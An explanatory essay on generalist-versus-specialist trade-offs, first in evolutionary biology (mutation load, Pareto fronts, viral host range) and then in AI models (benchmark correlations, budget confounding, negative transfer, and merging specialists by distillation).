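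Some single-celled plankton are more extreme generalists, because they both photosynthesize and eat other organisms. The review *Trait trade-offs in phagotrophic microalgae* found no clear evidence that this versatility has disadvantages, except perhaps in one group, the ciliates. Ecologists have assumed that it does, since plankton that have two ways of getting energy and can eat their competitors might otherwise dominate.

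*Heterotrophic eukaryotes show a slow-fast continuum, not a gleaner–exploiter trade-off* (Kiørboe and Thomas, 2020) compared published feeding rates for more than 500 species, from single cells to large mammals. Species that ate relatively fast when food was scarce also tended to eat relatively fast when it was abundant. Ecologists have often assumed instead that species good at finding scarce food, called gleaners, eat abundant food more slowly than species called exploiters. Under that trade-off, the two could coexist where the food supply varies, because neither would always do best.

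This result is about different amounts of food rather than different kinds, so it doesn't test whether a broad diet has disadvantages. It also concerns how fast species eat, whereas coexistence depends on population growth. Ecologists first described the gleaner–exploiter trade-off in terms of growth. A species that eats quickly at every food level may also need more food to maintain itself. A species with more energy can do well at two tasks that compete for that energy, which hides the trade-off when researchers compare it with species that have less.

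Thomas thinks another trade-off replaces the missing one. In the University of Geneva's *Biodiversity hypothesis called into question* (2020), he suggested that some species get more food whether it is scarce or plentiful because they take more risks, which also makes them more likely to be eaten. *Foraging trade-offs, flagellar arrangements, and flow architecture of planktonic protists* (Nielsen and Kiørboe, 2021) measured such a risk in single-celled plankton that beat whip-like flagella to draw food towards them. The currents that bring in food also attract predators that can sense moving water.

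### Costs without a direct trade-off

A generalist can fall behind even if no mutation helps in one environment and harms in another. Visher and Boots credit the biologists Tadeusz Kawecki and Michael Whitlock with explaining that selection for each environment is weaker in a generalist. Suppose a mutation raises reproduction by 2 percent in environment A and has no effect in environment B. Its advantage is 2 percent in a population that specializes in A, but only 1 percent in a generalist population that does half its reproducing there. Chance eliminates most new mutations while they are still rare. The probability that a beneficial one escapes is roughly twice its advantage, or about 4 percent in the specialist and 2 percent in the generalist.

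Harmful mutations also build up more in generalists. Suppose mutations that are harmful only in A arise at rate μ and reduce fitness there by s. In a specialist with one copy of each gene, the harmful version of a gene settles at a frequency of about μ/s, the point at which selection removes copies as fast as mutation adds them. If a generalist does a fraction p of its reproducing in A, selection against the harmful version is only ps, so the frequency settles at about μ/(ps). Multiplying each frequency by s gives the average loss of fitness in A, which is μ for the specialist and μ/p for the generalist. A generalist that reproduces equally in ten environments therefore loses ten times as much fitness in each as a specialist in that environment does.

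Whitlock pointed out that a generalist's larger population may make up for part of its disadvantage. If a generalist has twice the resources and twice the population of a specialist, twice as many beneficial mutations arise in it, and the same number escape early loss as in the specialist. But each takes longer to spread. With the advantages in the example above, a mutation takes about 1,400 generations to spread through a specialist population of one million and about 2,900 to spread through a generalist population of two million.

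Slow adaptation harms a population most when its environment keeps changing, for example when a parasite's hosts are evolving resistance. Bono and colleagues call the result lag load, the gap between a population's average fitness and that of the best possible genotype in its current environment. Specialists can also benefit from feedback, because as they become better suited to an environment, more of their reproduction happens there, which strengthens selection for further adaptation to it.

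Bono and colleagues add that generalists may have fewer useful mutations available, because a mutation that helps in one environment must not do too much damage in the others. They call this an evolvability cost, where evolvability is the capacity to produce variation useful for adaptation. In one set of φ6 experiments, generalists and specialists both adapted to a new host, but specialists did so through a wider range of mutations. When both the original host and a new one were present, specialists improved faster on the original. Bono and colleagues say these results support parts of their hypothesis, but that nobody has tested it explicitly.

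Specialization doesn't seem to restrict later evolution in the same way. *Narrowed host ranges do not constrain future host range expansion* (Andrews, Isaac and Duffy, 2026) found that φ6 viruses with narrowed host ranges readily evolved to infect both former hosts and new ones. Some reversed the earlier mutation, and others acquired a second one.

These explanations also have to allow for generalists that show no trade-off. In *Understanding specialism when the jack of all trades can be the master of all*, Remold (2012) argues that explaining both these generalists and the existence of specialists requires epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. Mutations that always helped in one environment and harmed in another could not produce generalists without a trade-off. If mutations differed only in how much they helped in each environment, selection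 for generalism should eventually combine the good ones and leave no specialists. With epistasis, the same mutation can carry a trade-off in one lineage but not in another, so whether a lineage achieves breadth without a trade-off depends partly on its history.

### Why cost-free breadth may be temporary

A generalist may show no trade-off because it can still improve at everything. Suppose that in the bird model, a type's abilities for seeds and insects can't add up to more than 1. A type with an ability of 0.3 for each can evolve to 0.5 for each. It has then reached the Pareto front and can get better at seeds only by getting worse at insects. A biologist who saw only the first stage would wrongly conclude that there was no trade-off.

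Visher and Boots describe how Li and colleagues found a front of this kind in yeast. Specialists performed best on each metabolic function, and no type reached the highest level on all of them. Many types lay below the front, where one mutation could improve several functions at once. In a 2015 experiment, Satterwhite and Tim Cooper (not Vaughn Cooper) found that generalists at first adapted to several resources as fast as specialists did to one, but later fell behind.

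*Trade-Offs Predicted by Metabolic Network Structure Give Rise to Evolutionary Specialization* reports the same sequence in microbes that evolved on the sugar galactose. At the first of three checks, some strains grew better on galactose but worse on fructose, while others had improved on galactose without that loss. At the second and third checks, further improvement on galactose came only with worse growth on fructose. Populations supplied with both sugars evolved a specialist on each and no generalist.

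The yeast that beat specialists in their own environment in Fasanello and colleagues' experiment could also fit this account. The specialists had evolved for only about 500 generations and may still have been well below the front. Fasanello and colleagues suggest that changing conditions helped some lineages find solutions that are hard to reach in a constant environment. If so, a specialist that later found the same solution might still improve on it by giving up breadth.

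This account risks circularity, as the search for hidden niches did, because a biologist can always suppose that a cost-free generalist hasn't reached the front yet. But it does predict that costs should appear as adaptation continues, and they did appear with galactose and fructose. In Lenski's populations with normal mutation rates, gains on other foods still outnumbered losses after 50,000 generations on glucose, so if a front limits those bacteria, most of them had not reached it.

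### Why specialists persist

Premise 1 doesn't depend on why a generalist falls short, because one that adapts too slowly can leave room for specialists just as one with a direct trade-off can. But the cause affects how long that room lasts. A direct trade-off keeps g below 1 for as long as the constraint holds, but a lag lasts only while the environment keeps changing. If its hosts stopped evolving, a generalist could catch up. If specialists are narrow only because their unused functions have decayed, g can still be 1, and a generalist with the same upkeep would then displace them.

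Levins inferred from the continuing presence of specialists that breadth is a disadvantage. That inference is weaker if specialists are common partly because generalists keep producing them, which may be the case. Bono and colleagues cite strong evidence from bacteria that generalist lineages give rise to specialists more often than the reverse. If specialist lineages also die out sooner, there could always be many specialists even though few of their lineages last. Visher and Boots report that specialist lineages generally tend to go extinct at higher rates, but Bono and colleagues say that only a few systems support the idea.

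## Can a trade-off exist when the best AI models lead on most tests?

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, such as exam questions or programming tasks, on which developers score their models. One model can lead on many benchmarks even when every model faces a trade-off between breadth and performance on individual tasks, provided that some models have far more resources than others.

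### One factor behind most scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on different benchmarks. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rankings on benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed nearly as well as rankings on benchmarks from the same category.

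People's test scores show a similar pattern. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, and he proposed a single general ability behind them. Researchers often measure such a factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation among test-takers as possible. In people, this sum, called the first principal component, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

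The share for AI models depends on the models, the tests and the method. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half, using data from an index that combines 39 benchmarks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) gives 66 percent across 12 tests, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75 percent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer found 90 percent, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

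A second component describes the variation that remains after the first. In Epoch AI's data it was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer through many steps, compared with vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Krakauer's second component accounted for 7 percent of the variation and separated school arithmetic and short programming tasks from competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

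These contrasts are weak evidence of a trade-off. The method requires the second component to be independent of the first, so when every benchmark has a positive weight in the first, some must have negative weights in the second. Krakauer also removed the first component and found that seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then correlated negatively, with an average correlation of −0.24 across all ten. He took the negative correlations that persisted over time as a sign of real trade-offs. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so what was left of each model's scores after removing it had to add up to nearly zero, which by itself makes the average correlation about −0.25.

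The pattern among the pairs shows that models have different strengths. A model that was unusually good at school arithmetic for its overall level tended to be weaker at graduate-level science than that level would predict. But the two scores correlated positively before Krakauer removed the first component, so models that were better at arithmetic also tended to be better at science.

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do it all because customers want models with many abilities. Epoch AI considers Claude's profile slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. In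 a contingent world, a general model could lead in every area because its developer can pay for every improvement.

### How unequal budgets hide a trade-off

Biologists have a similar puzzle about reproduction and survival. An animal that spends more energy on its young should have less for staying alive. But Pilakouta, Hanlon and Smiseth (2024), in *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality*, cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which reports that researchers often find little or no sign of this trade-off. Another meta-analysis found that genes associated with better survival tended to go with better performance in other respects.

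In 1986 the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained how this could happen. In their model, each individual acquires a total amount of resources, T, and divides it between two uses, x and y. Since x + y = T, every unit that goes to x is lost to y, and each individual faces a strict trade-off. Across a population, however, the covariance of x and y, which has the same sign as their correlation, is

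Cov(x, y) = ¼ [Var(T) − Var(x − y)]

Var(T) measures how much individuals differ in what they acquire, and Var(x − y) measures how much they differ in their preference for one use over the other. If Var(T) is larger, the two traits correlate positively. Household spending often works this way. A family that spends more on its house has less left for a car, but families with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars too, because they have more money.

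Pilakouta and colleagues found signs of this in burying beetles, which raise their larvae on the carcasses of small animals. Parents that cared for their larvae longer also lived slightly longer afterwards, probably because some beetles were in better condition to begin with, though the experiment did not measure how many resources each had acquired.

The same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose three developers divide their training compute between mathematics and law, and a model's ability in each subject rises with the compute spent on it. The last two columns of the table apply each developer's split to the same budget of 100.

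| Model | Actual budget | Spent on maths | Spent on law | Maths with a budget of 100 | Law with a budget of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The correlation between maths and law scores is 0.96 with the actual budgets, and model C leads in both subjects. With equal budgets, the correlation is −1.

A specialist that puts a compute budget of 30 entirely into maths would still lose to model C at maths, by 30 to 50. A specialist with a budget of 100 would beat model C by 100 to 50. A league table that included only the smaller specialist would show model C winning at everything, even though half of model C's compute did not improve its maths.

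Learning law might help a model with maths. If each unit spent on law is worth s units of maths training, model C's effective spending on maths is 50 + 50s. It catches up with the larger specialist only when s reaches 1. It beats the smaller specialist even when s is 0, so that lead is no evidence of how much skill carries over from law to maths.

Real models differ enormously in resources. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to correlate more strongly, because models released far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. When Krakauer removed the part of each score that a model's release date would predict, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent.

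Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar adjustment for parameter count, using scores on 19 tasks from a public leaderboard. The adjustment reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. In the unadjusted scores, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the tasks' shared variation, which Kearns interprets as mostly a proxy for model size. That interpretation is uncertain because the factor also split up when Kearns rescaled the scores without adjusting for size.

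Neither adjustment makes budgets equal. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data. The remaining positive correlations could come from those differences, from skills that carry over between tasks, or from both.

### Comparisons that hold resources equal

To find out whether breadth reduces performance on individual tasks, researchers have to compare generalists and specialists that have the same resources. They can do this in several ways, which test different things.

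| Held equal | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Whether a network of a given size can hold many skills as well as it can hold one |
| Training compute | Whether spreading a fixed training budget over many tasks lowers performance on each |
| Data for the task in question | Whether adding data from other tasks helps or harms |
| Running cost | Which model does the task better for the same cost per use |

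Two models can be equal in some of these respects and very unequal in others. Suppose two models each have 10 billion parameters. One is a legal model trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of law. The other is a general model trained on the same legal text plus nine trillion tokens from other fields. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the legal model uses about 6 × 10^22 operations and the general model about 6 × 10^23. If the general model is better at law, the other fields probably helped. But it also had ten times the compute, so its lead doesn't show that training on other fields was the best use of that compute.

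However, the legal developer might have trouble using the extra compute. If only a trillion tokens of good legal text exist, the developer can use more compute to train a larger network or make more passes over the same text, but not to get new examples. At large compute budgets, a general model would then lose little legal performance by being broad, because the specialist would have no useful way left to put more compute into law.

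When a specialist, such as a legal model, is made by fine-tuning a general model, researchers must decide whether to count the general model's training as part of the specialist's. If they count only the fine-tuning, the comparison tests whether tailoring an existing model is worthwhile. If they count both, it tests whether all that training would have been better used on a general model.

Premise 3, that general models face lasting trade-offs, is mainly about fixed training resources. Running cost matters more directly to premise 1, because a type that is best at everything must match its rivals on cost as well as quality. Buyers have no reason to care whether a comparison is fair, so the maths specialist with a budget of 30 may lose its customers to model C even though breadth greatly reduces performance in that example. Specialists benefit from a trade-off only if someone is willing to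 fund them well enough.

Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, describe the trade-off as one between generality and accuracy at a fixed level of complexity. By complexity they mean the total effort needed to create, run and maintain a model, including its infrastructure, its governance and the work of specialised staff. They build on earlier accounts of scientific models, including one from 1966 by Levins, whose fitness sets describe a similar limit on organisms. With accuracy A, generality G and simplicity S, their formula is

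S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β

where α and β set the shape of the curve. If α is 2 and β is 1, each level of simplicity gives a quarter-circle, A² + G² = 1 − S. A specialist with G = 0.1 and S = 0.5 has an accuracy of 0.70. A more complex general model, with G = 0.6 and S = 0.1, has an accuracy of 0.73 and so beats the specialist on both measures. A specialist as complex as that general model would reach 0.94.

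Hasan and colleagues use these curves to explain how GPT-4 could overtake a smaller model specialised in finance. They assume the shape of the curves rather than estimating it from data, so their account shows how a trade-off could be compatible with such a result but is not evidence that one exists. Complexity would also be hard to hold fixed in an experiment, because it combines things as different as computing and legal compliance.

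### What the no-free-lunch theorems cover

Goldfeder and colleagues rested part of their case for specialization on the no-free-lunch theorems, mathematical results that Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. The theorems concern methods of searching for the best solution to a problem. Averaged over all possible problems, with each counted equally, any two methods that never try the same solution twice perform equally well.

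Wolpert proved a related theorem about learning from examples. For example, suppose there are four objects, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner sees the labels of three. Of the 16 possible ways to label the four objects, two match what the learner has seen, one with a 0 on the last object and one with a 1. If both are equally likely, every method of guessing the last label is right half the time.

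Nearly all the problems in such an average have no pattern to learn. Of all possible long lists of labels, fewer than one in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than the list itself. Micah Goldblum and colleagues based their reply on this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). They argued that real datasets are highly compressible, and that neural networks share a bias towards simple patterns that suits many kinds of data. For example, they found that networks designed for images could also learn from unrelated tables of data, and that language models favour simple sequences of numbers even before training.

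This reply does not prove that one method is best for every real task. A method designed around a particular problem's structure can still do better on that problem. But the theorems give no reason to expect this, because specialized methods do no better than general ones when averaged over all possible problems.

The theorems also compare methods of learning, while the argument about coexistence compares trained models. A developer can use the same method to train a general model on everything and a specialist on law. Whether the general model is worse at law depends on the network, the data and the budget.

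### When a generalist could match every specialist

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, derives a condition under which breadth would not reduce accuracy. The theory treats a language model as sorting possible states of the world into groups and predicting the next token from the group. A model that puts two states in the same group makes the same prediction for both.

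Loss measures how badly a model predicts. Dalla Riva divides the lowest loss a given grouping allows into the uncertainty that would remain even if the exact state of the world were known and the excess loss that comes from grouping together states that lead to different text. Suppose two states are equally likely and, in a certain context, the next token is always "yes" in one and always "no" in the other. A model that distinguishes the states can predict the token with certainty, while a model that merges them can do no better than even odds, which adds one bit of loss. If that context makes up a tenth of the training data and the states make no difference elsewhere, the excess loss is 0.1 bits per token.

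The excess loss is zero exactly when the model keeps apart every pair of states that its training contexts distinguish. It is an average over contexts, and no context can contribute less than zero, so if a general model's average is zero, its excess is zero on every task in its training. A specialist's loss can't go below the uncertainty that remains, so the specialist can at best tie with the generalist on its own task.

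This conclusion assumes that the general model can keep all the distinctions its tasks require. Dalla Riva proves that if no model of the available kind can do so, some excess loss is unavoidable. A specialist can then perform better because it needs only the distinctions that matter for its own task.

How much memory a generalist needs depends on how much its tasks overlap. Suppose two tasks each require a model to distinguish eight groups of states. If both tasks use the same groups, a generalist needs to distinguish only those eight, which takes three bits. If the groupings are unrelated, it may need to distinguish all 64 combinations, which takes six bits, as much as two specialists need together. The generalist could then match both specialists in accuracy but might cost more to run than either one.

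The theorem also assumes that a model uses the distinctions it keeps as well as possible. Dalla Riva calls any shortfall a decoding gap and leaves its size in real models as an open problem. A general model could retain everything a lawyer needs and still use it less well than a legal model does. It could also lack a distinction that matters in practice but rarely appeared in its training data. Prompting can't supply a distinction the model can't make, though further training might.

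Dalla Riva tested parts of the theory on very small language models, where the relevant quantities could be calculated directly, and does not claim that commercial models reach zero excess loss. Greater scale does not guarantee zero excess loss, because although a larger network can keep more distinctions, broader training data may also require it to keep more.

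## What does one model lose by learning many tasks?

A general model uses the same parameters for all its tasks, so training on one task can change its performance on the others. Researchers call a loss in performance negative transfer and a gain positive transfer, and both can occur in the same model. The balance between them depends on how much the model can store, the order in which it learns the tasks and how its developer divides training among them.

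### How one task's training affects another

In each training step, a developer runs the model on a batch of examples and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased. The step then moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. If a batch contains two tasks with gradients g₁ and g₂, the loss on task 1 changes by about

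−η(g₁·g₁ + g₁·g₂)

where η is the size of the step, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The first term is the progress that task 1's own examples produce. The second is the effect of task 2, which can help or hurt.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and g₁ is (1, 0). If g₂ is (−0.5, 1), then g₁·g₂ is −0.5, and task 2 cancels half of the progress on task 1. If g₂ is (0.5, 1), task 1 improves one and a half times as fast as it would alone. If g₂ is (−5, 10), ten times its value in the first case, task 1 gets worse. The damage therefore depends on the sizes of g₁ and g₂ as well as on whether the tasks conflict.

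Two tasks that conflict at one training step may still be compatible, because later steps may reach parameters that suit both. The model loses performance permanently only if a constraint persists, such as a limit on how much its parameters can store.

### Limited storage

In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) tested this limit with invented phone books. A small model with 12.9 million parameters had to memorise two books of 80,000 entries each. Every entry paired a random six-letter name with a random 22-digit number, and the numbers in one book amount to about 5.8 million bits. The researchers trained one model on both books for part of the compute budget, then made two copies and trained one copy on each book.

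When the books had no entries in common, accuracy was highest if the shared phase took 20 to 40 percent of the compute. With a longer shared phase, accuracy fell towards zero, which Seto and colleagues attribute to the model being unable to memorise both books. When the books were identical, more shared training was always better. Some shared training helped even with unrelated books, presumably because both copies had to learn to match names to numbers.

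The same researchers built a storage limit into a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. Suppose a model with N parameters trains on general data and then on Dₖ tokens from one subject. The formula adds a penalty for breadth equal to

Eₚ × 1/(1 + (N/Nₛ)^γ₁) × 1/(1 + (Dₖ/Dₛ)^γ₂)

where Eₚ, Nₛ, Dₛ and the two exponents are constants that the researchers estimate from training runs. Without any training on the subject alone, the last factor is 1, and a model with Nₛ parameters has half the maximum penalty. If γ₁ is 1, a model nine times as large has a tenth of it.

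When Seto and colleagues chose the formula for this law, before fitting it, they assumed that the penalty disappears as models grow. The law, fitted to runs with at most 1.3 billion parameters, did predict the losses of models with 2.7 billion parameters, with an average error of 0.012. This is good evidence that the law holds for models of roughly this size, but weak evidence for models hundreds of times larger.

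Research on languages had already suggested that model size matters. In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook trained models of a fixed size on increasing numbers of languages. At first, languages with little text gained from the others, but beyond a certain number of languages overall performance fell. They called this the curse of multilinguality and found that a larger model could reduce it. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues fitted a scaling law to hundreds of multilingual training runs. It implies that a developer can double the number of languages without losing performance by using a somewhat larger model and less than twice the data. Each language then has less text, so learning some languages must improve performance in others.

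Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues got a similar result in 2023 for models that combine text, images and speech. They fitted scaling laws to pairs of data types and found that some pairs, such as speech and text, competed in small models but helped each other in models that were large enough and had enough data.

### Forgetting

Models usually learn in stages, and later training can overwrite what earlier training put into the parameters. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained specialists from a model that handles both images and text. The table compares the original model with three specialists, each trained further on only one subject.

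| Model | Science and maths | Questions about images | Documents and charts | Locating items on a screen | Physical surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 58.2 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Science and maths specialist | 72.9 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 15.9 | 51.5 |
| Image question specialist | 63.1 | 66.4 | 56.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 |
| Physical surroundings specialist | 50.6 | 58.4 | 72.1 | 60.0 | 56.0 |

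Training on science and maths cut the score for locating items on a screen from 51.3 to 15.9 but improved document reading. Training on questions about images had the opposite effects on those two subjects. The steep fall in the screen score may partly reflect a change in how the model writes its answers, because locating an item requires exact coordinates.

Forgetting affects general models too, since their developers keep adding skills. Developers can limit it by including examples of earlier tasks in later training, but these examples take up part of the training budget.

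### Merging separately trained specialists

In 2026 several developers trained specialists separately and then combined them, instead of training every skill together. The South Korean company Upstage did this for Solar Open 2, a general model that uses 15 billion of its 250 billion parameters for each token. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first trained a general version and then made twelve specialists. Three cover reasoning in maths, science and programming. Five cover work with tools, such as searching or editing files, and four cover behaviour such as following instructions and declining to answer when appropriate.

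Each specialist learned from worked examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. Upstage then combined the specialists using multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of one or more others.

1. The general model, called the student, receives a prompt from one of the twelve subjects and writes its own answer.
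2. The specialist in that subject, called the teacher, calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible token at every point in that answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The measure of how far apart they are is the sum, over all possible tokens v, of

p(v) × ln(p(v)/q(v))

where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The sum is then about 0.51, and it falls to zero only if the student matches the teacher exactly. The student learns from its own answers because it will later have to continue from its own mistakes, which a teacher's answers would not contain.

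Some developers add a reward for correct answers, which could let the student surpass its teachers. Upstage left this reward out because it aimed to match twelve strong specialists. Its evaluation compares the merged model with other companies' models, so it doesn't measure how much of the specialists' skill was lost in merging.

*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 combines more than ten teachers in this way and Kimi K3 combines nine. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes merging experts by on-policy distillation. This approach lets developers give each specialist its own data and rewards, and change one without retraining the rest. Customers still get a single model, which is cheaper to serve than a dozen. Karpathy described a similar pressure to merge a good coding model back into the main one.

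### Unequal shares of the training signal

Gao and colleagues measured how much a model with 3 billion parameters loses by learning maths, programming and following instructions together. They trained the model on a mixture of all three subjects, and it scored 25.67 on average. They then trained three copies by reinforcement learning, one per subject. With each copy handling its own subject, the average was 32.35, which is 6.68 points higher.

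A single student distilled from the three specialists without any corrections scored 28.05, recovering only 35.6 percent of the gain. It lost the most in instruction following, where it scored 6.16 points below a student that had learned only from the instruction teacher. The gap in maths was 1.89 points.

One possible cause was that the teachers disagreed. To test this, Gao and colleagues had all three teachers score the same tokens. The highest of the three probabilities was more than about 2.7 times the lowest on only 0.62 percent of tokens. Leaving the most disputed tokens out of training lowered the student's average score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. So disagreement was probably not the main problem. The test compared only the teachers' outputs, though, and gradients can conflict inside a network even when outputs are similar.

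Answer length mattered much more. Instruction following supplied 20.3 percent of the prompts but only 0.99 percent of the tokens that contributed to the gradient. This was because every token counted equally, and its answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 in maths and programming. Similarly, selection on a generalist organism is weaker in an environment where it does little of its reproducing.

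Gao and colleagues made three corrections. First, they weighted tokens so that each subject had a third of the total weight, which made each instruction token count about 48 times as much as a token from the other subjects. They then shifted weight towards the subjects in which the student was still furthest from its teacher. When they shifted it the other way, training collapsed at step 74. Finally, when making several updates from one batch of answers, they recalculated the student's probabilities before each update, because the student had changed since generating the answers.

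| Training method | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain |
|---|---|---|
| One update per batch, no corrections | 28.05 | 35.6% |
| One update per batch, equal token shares | 29.22 | 53.1% |
| One update per batch, equal shares and extra weight for larger gaps | 29.94 | 63.9% |
| Four updates per batch, no corrections | 29.28 | 54.0% |
| Four updates per batch, all three corrections | 31.24 | 83.4% |
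| Three separate students, one per subject | 31.55 | 88.0% |
| Three specialists | 32.35 | 100% |

The corrections account for only part of the rise from 35.6 to 83.4 percent, because Gao and colleagues also changed the batches. The new batches alone recovered 54.0 percent. The corrections added the other 29 percentage points, so misallocated training still explains much of the original loss.

The corrected student still missed 16.6 percent of the gain, mostly because of distillation itself rather than breadth. Three separate students, each learning one subject from one teacher, missed 12 percent. Putting all three subjects into one student accounts for the remaining 4.6 percent, or 0.31 points on the tests.

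### How much loss remains

Even that small loss may come from imperfect training. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, repeated the Open-MOPD experiment with more careful tuning. Their merged student scored 32.6 and the specialists 32.5. They chose the student's settings on the same benchmarks they used for the final scores, which favours the student.

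Their main experiments avoided this problem by using separate data to choose settings. With 8-billion-parameter models, four distillation methods recovered 96.9 to 99.3 percent of the specialists' gains. One of them, simply imitating the teachers' successful answers, took less than a tenth of the training time of on-policy distillation.

Model size mattered more when Xie and colleagues merged specialists without further training. This method subtracts the original model's parameters from each specialist's, then adds a weighted combination of the differences to the original. It recovered 99.0 percent of the gains with 8 billion parameters but 87.3 percent with 1.7 billion. It also worked less well for three specialists in similar tasks than for specialists in maths, following instructions and database work. Similar tasks can therefore interfere with each other more than dissimilar ones, the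 opposite of the pattern Leiby and Marx looked for in bacteria.

The clearest sign of a trade-off came from a 1.7-billion-parameter student model trained to match 8-billion-parameter specialists. When it imitated their answers, it recovered 99.3 percent of their gains on three interactive tasks but lost an average of 14.8 points on other tests. With on-policy distillation, it recovered only 73.3 percent of the gains but lost 3.3 points. The losses were forgetting, since the training included none of the other tasks, and the experiment doesn't show whether including some of them would have prevented it.

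Chang and colleagues merged five specialists by averaging their parameter changes and then distilling briefly. The merged model averaged 69.8, compared with 70.9 when the best specialist handles each subject. It scored 57.1 on physical surroundings, above the 56.0 of that subject's own specialist, partly because other specialists were better at some of the tests. Open-MOPD's three corrections lowered the score in this setting from 69.0 to 68.5, so they don't help in every setting.

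A merged model can also surpass all its teachers. In Huang, Huang and colleagues' *Train4Merge* (2026), one student learned from three specialists trained by reinforcement learning and achieved 138 percent of their average gain. Students that each learned from only one of these teachers did better still, averaging 62.3 across the three subjects, against 60.0 for the merged student and 58.4 for the teachers. The merged student's advantage over its teachers therefore need not reflect positive transfer between subjects. Part of the gap between the separate students and the merged one may arise because the researchers could pick the best moment in training for each separate student, but had to pick a single moment for the merged one.

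Apart from the experiment with larger teachers, these comparisons use models with the same number of parameters. They suggest that one network can hold the gains of several specialists almost as well as the gains of one. The new skills may need little room. In Xie and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models, training changed the attention parameters by less than 0.7 percent. These parameters control how the model combines information from different tokens. Memorising random phone numbers takes much more room.

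The comparisons do not hold training compute equal. A merged model benefits from the training of every specialist and from the distillation that follows, while each specialist benefits only from its own training. The comparisons therefore do not show whether a developer with a fixed training budget would do better to build one model or several.

### Splitting a fixed training budget

Seto and colleagues compared one model with several, using the same amount of training compute. They sorted a large collection of web text into 16 groups by subject and first trained one model on all of it. They then made 16 copies, continued training each on one group, and sent each test question to the copy trained on the most similar group.

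Seto and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 340 billion tokens, then trained copies of it separately on about 24 billion tokens each, using 720 billion tokens in total. On five kinds of specialised text, including legal opinions and scientific papers, the copies' perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, averaged 9.3 percent lower than that of a single model trained on everything throughout. The copies also did 1.5 to 2 percent better on general question benchmarks. The researchers estimate that at large training budgets, a single model would need up to 50 times as much data to match the copies' loss.

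This is the strongest evidence here that breadth uses up training compute. But the 16 copies have about 21 billion parameters in total, compared with 1.3 billion in the single model, so some of their advantage may come from greater storage capacity. Copies with 1.3 billion parameters did worse than a general model with 6.7 billion parameters and the same training compute. Copies with 2.7 billion parameters did 0.6 percent better than that model. They had 43 billion parameters in total but used less compute per question.

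A general model can also have this kind of extra storage. Solar Open 2, for example, is a mixture of experts, a network with many sub-networks that uses only a few of them for each token. A developer could put all 16 copies behind one service that customers would see as a single product. The benefits of splitting are therefore a reason to expect specialized parts, but those parts don't have to belong to competing systems.

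The copies also depended on the shared phase. Models trained only on their own group from the beginning did much worse than a single model trained on everything. The subjects evidently had a lot in common that was more efficient to learn once.

Larger models needed more shared training before splitting helped. Among the smaller models, the number of tokens required rose roughly in proportion to size. With a fixed amount of data, increasing model size therefore favours keeping a single general model. If a developer increases data in proportion to size, the case for splitting may hardly change, and if data grows faster than size, that case gets stronger.

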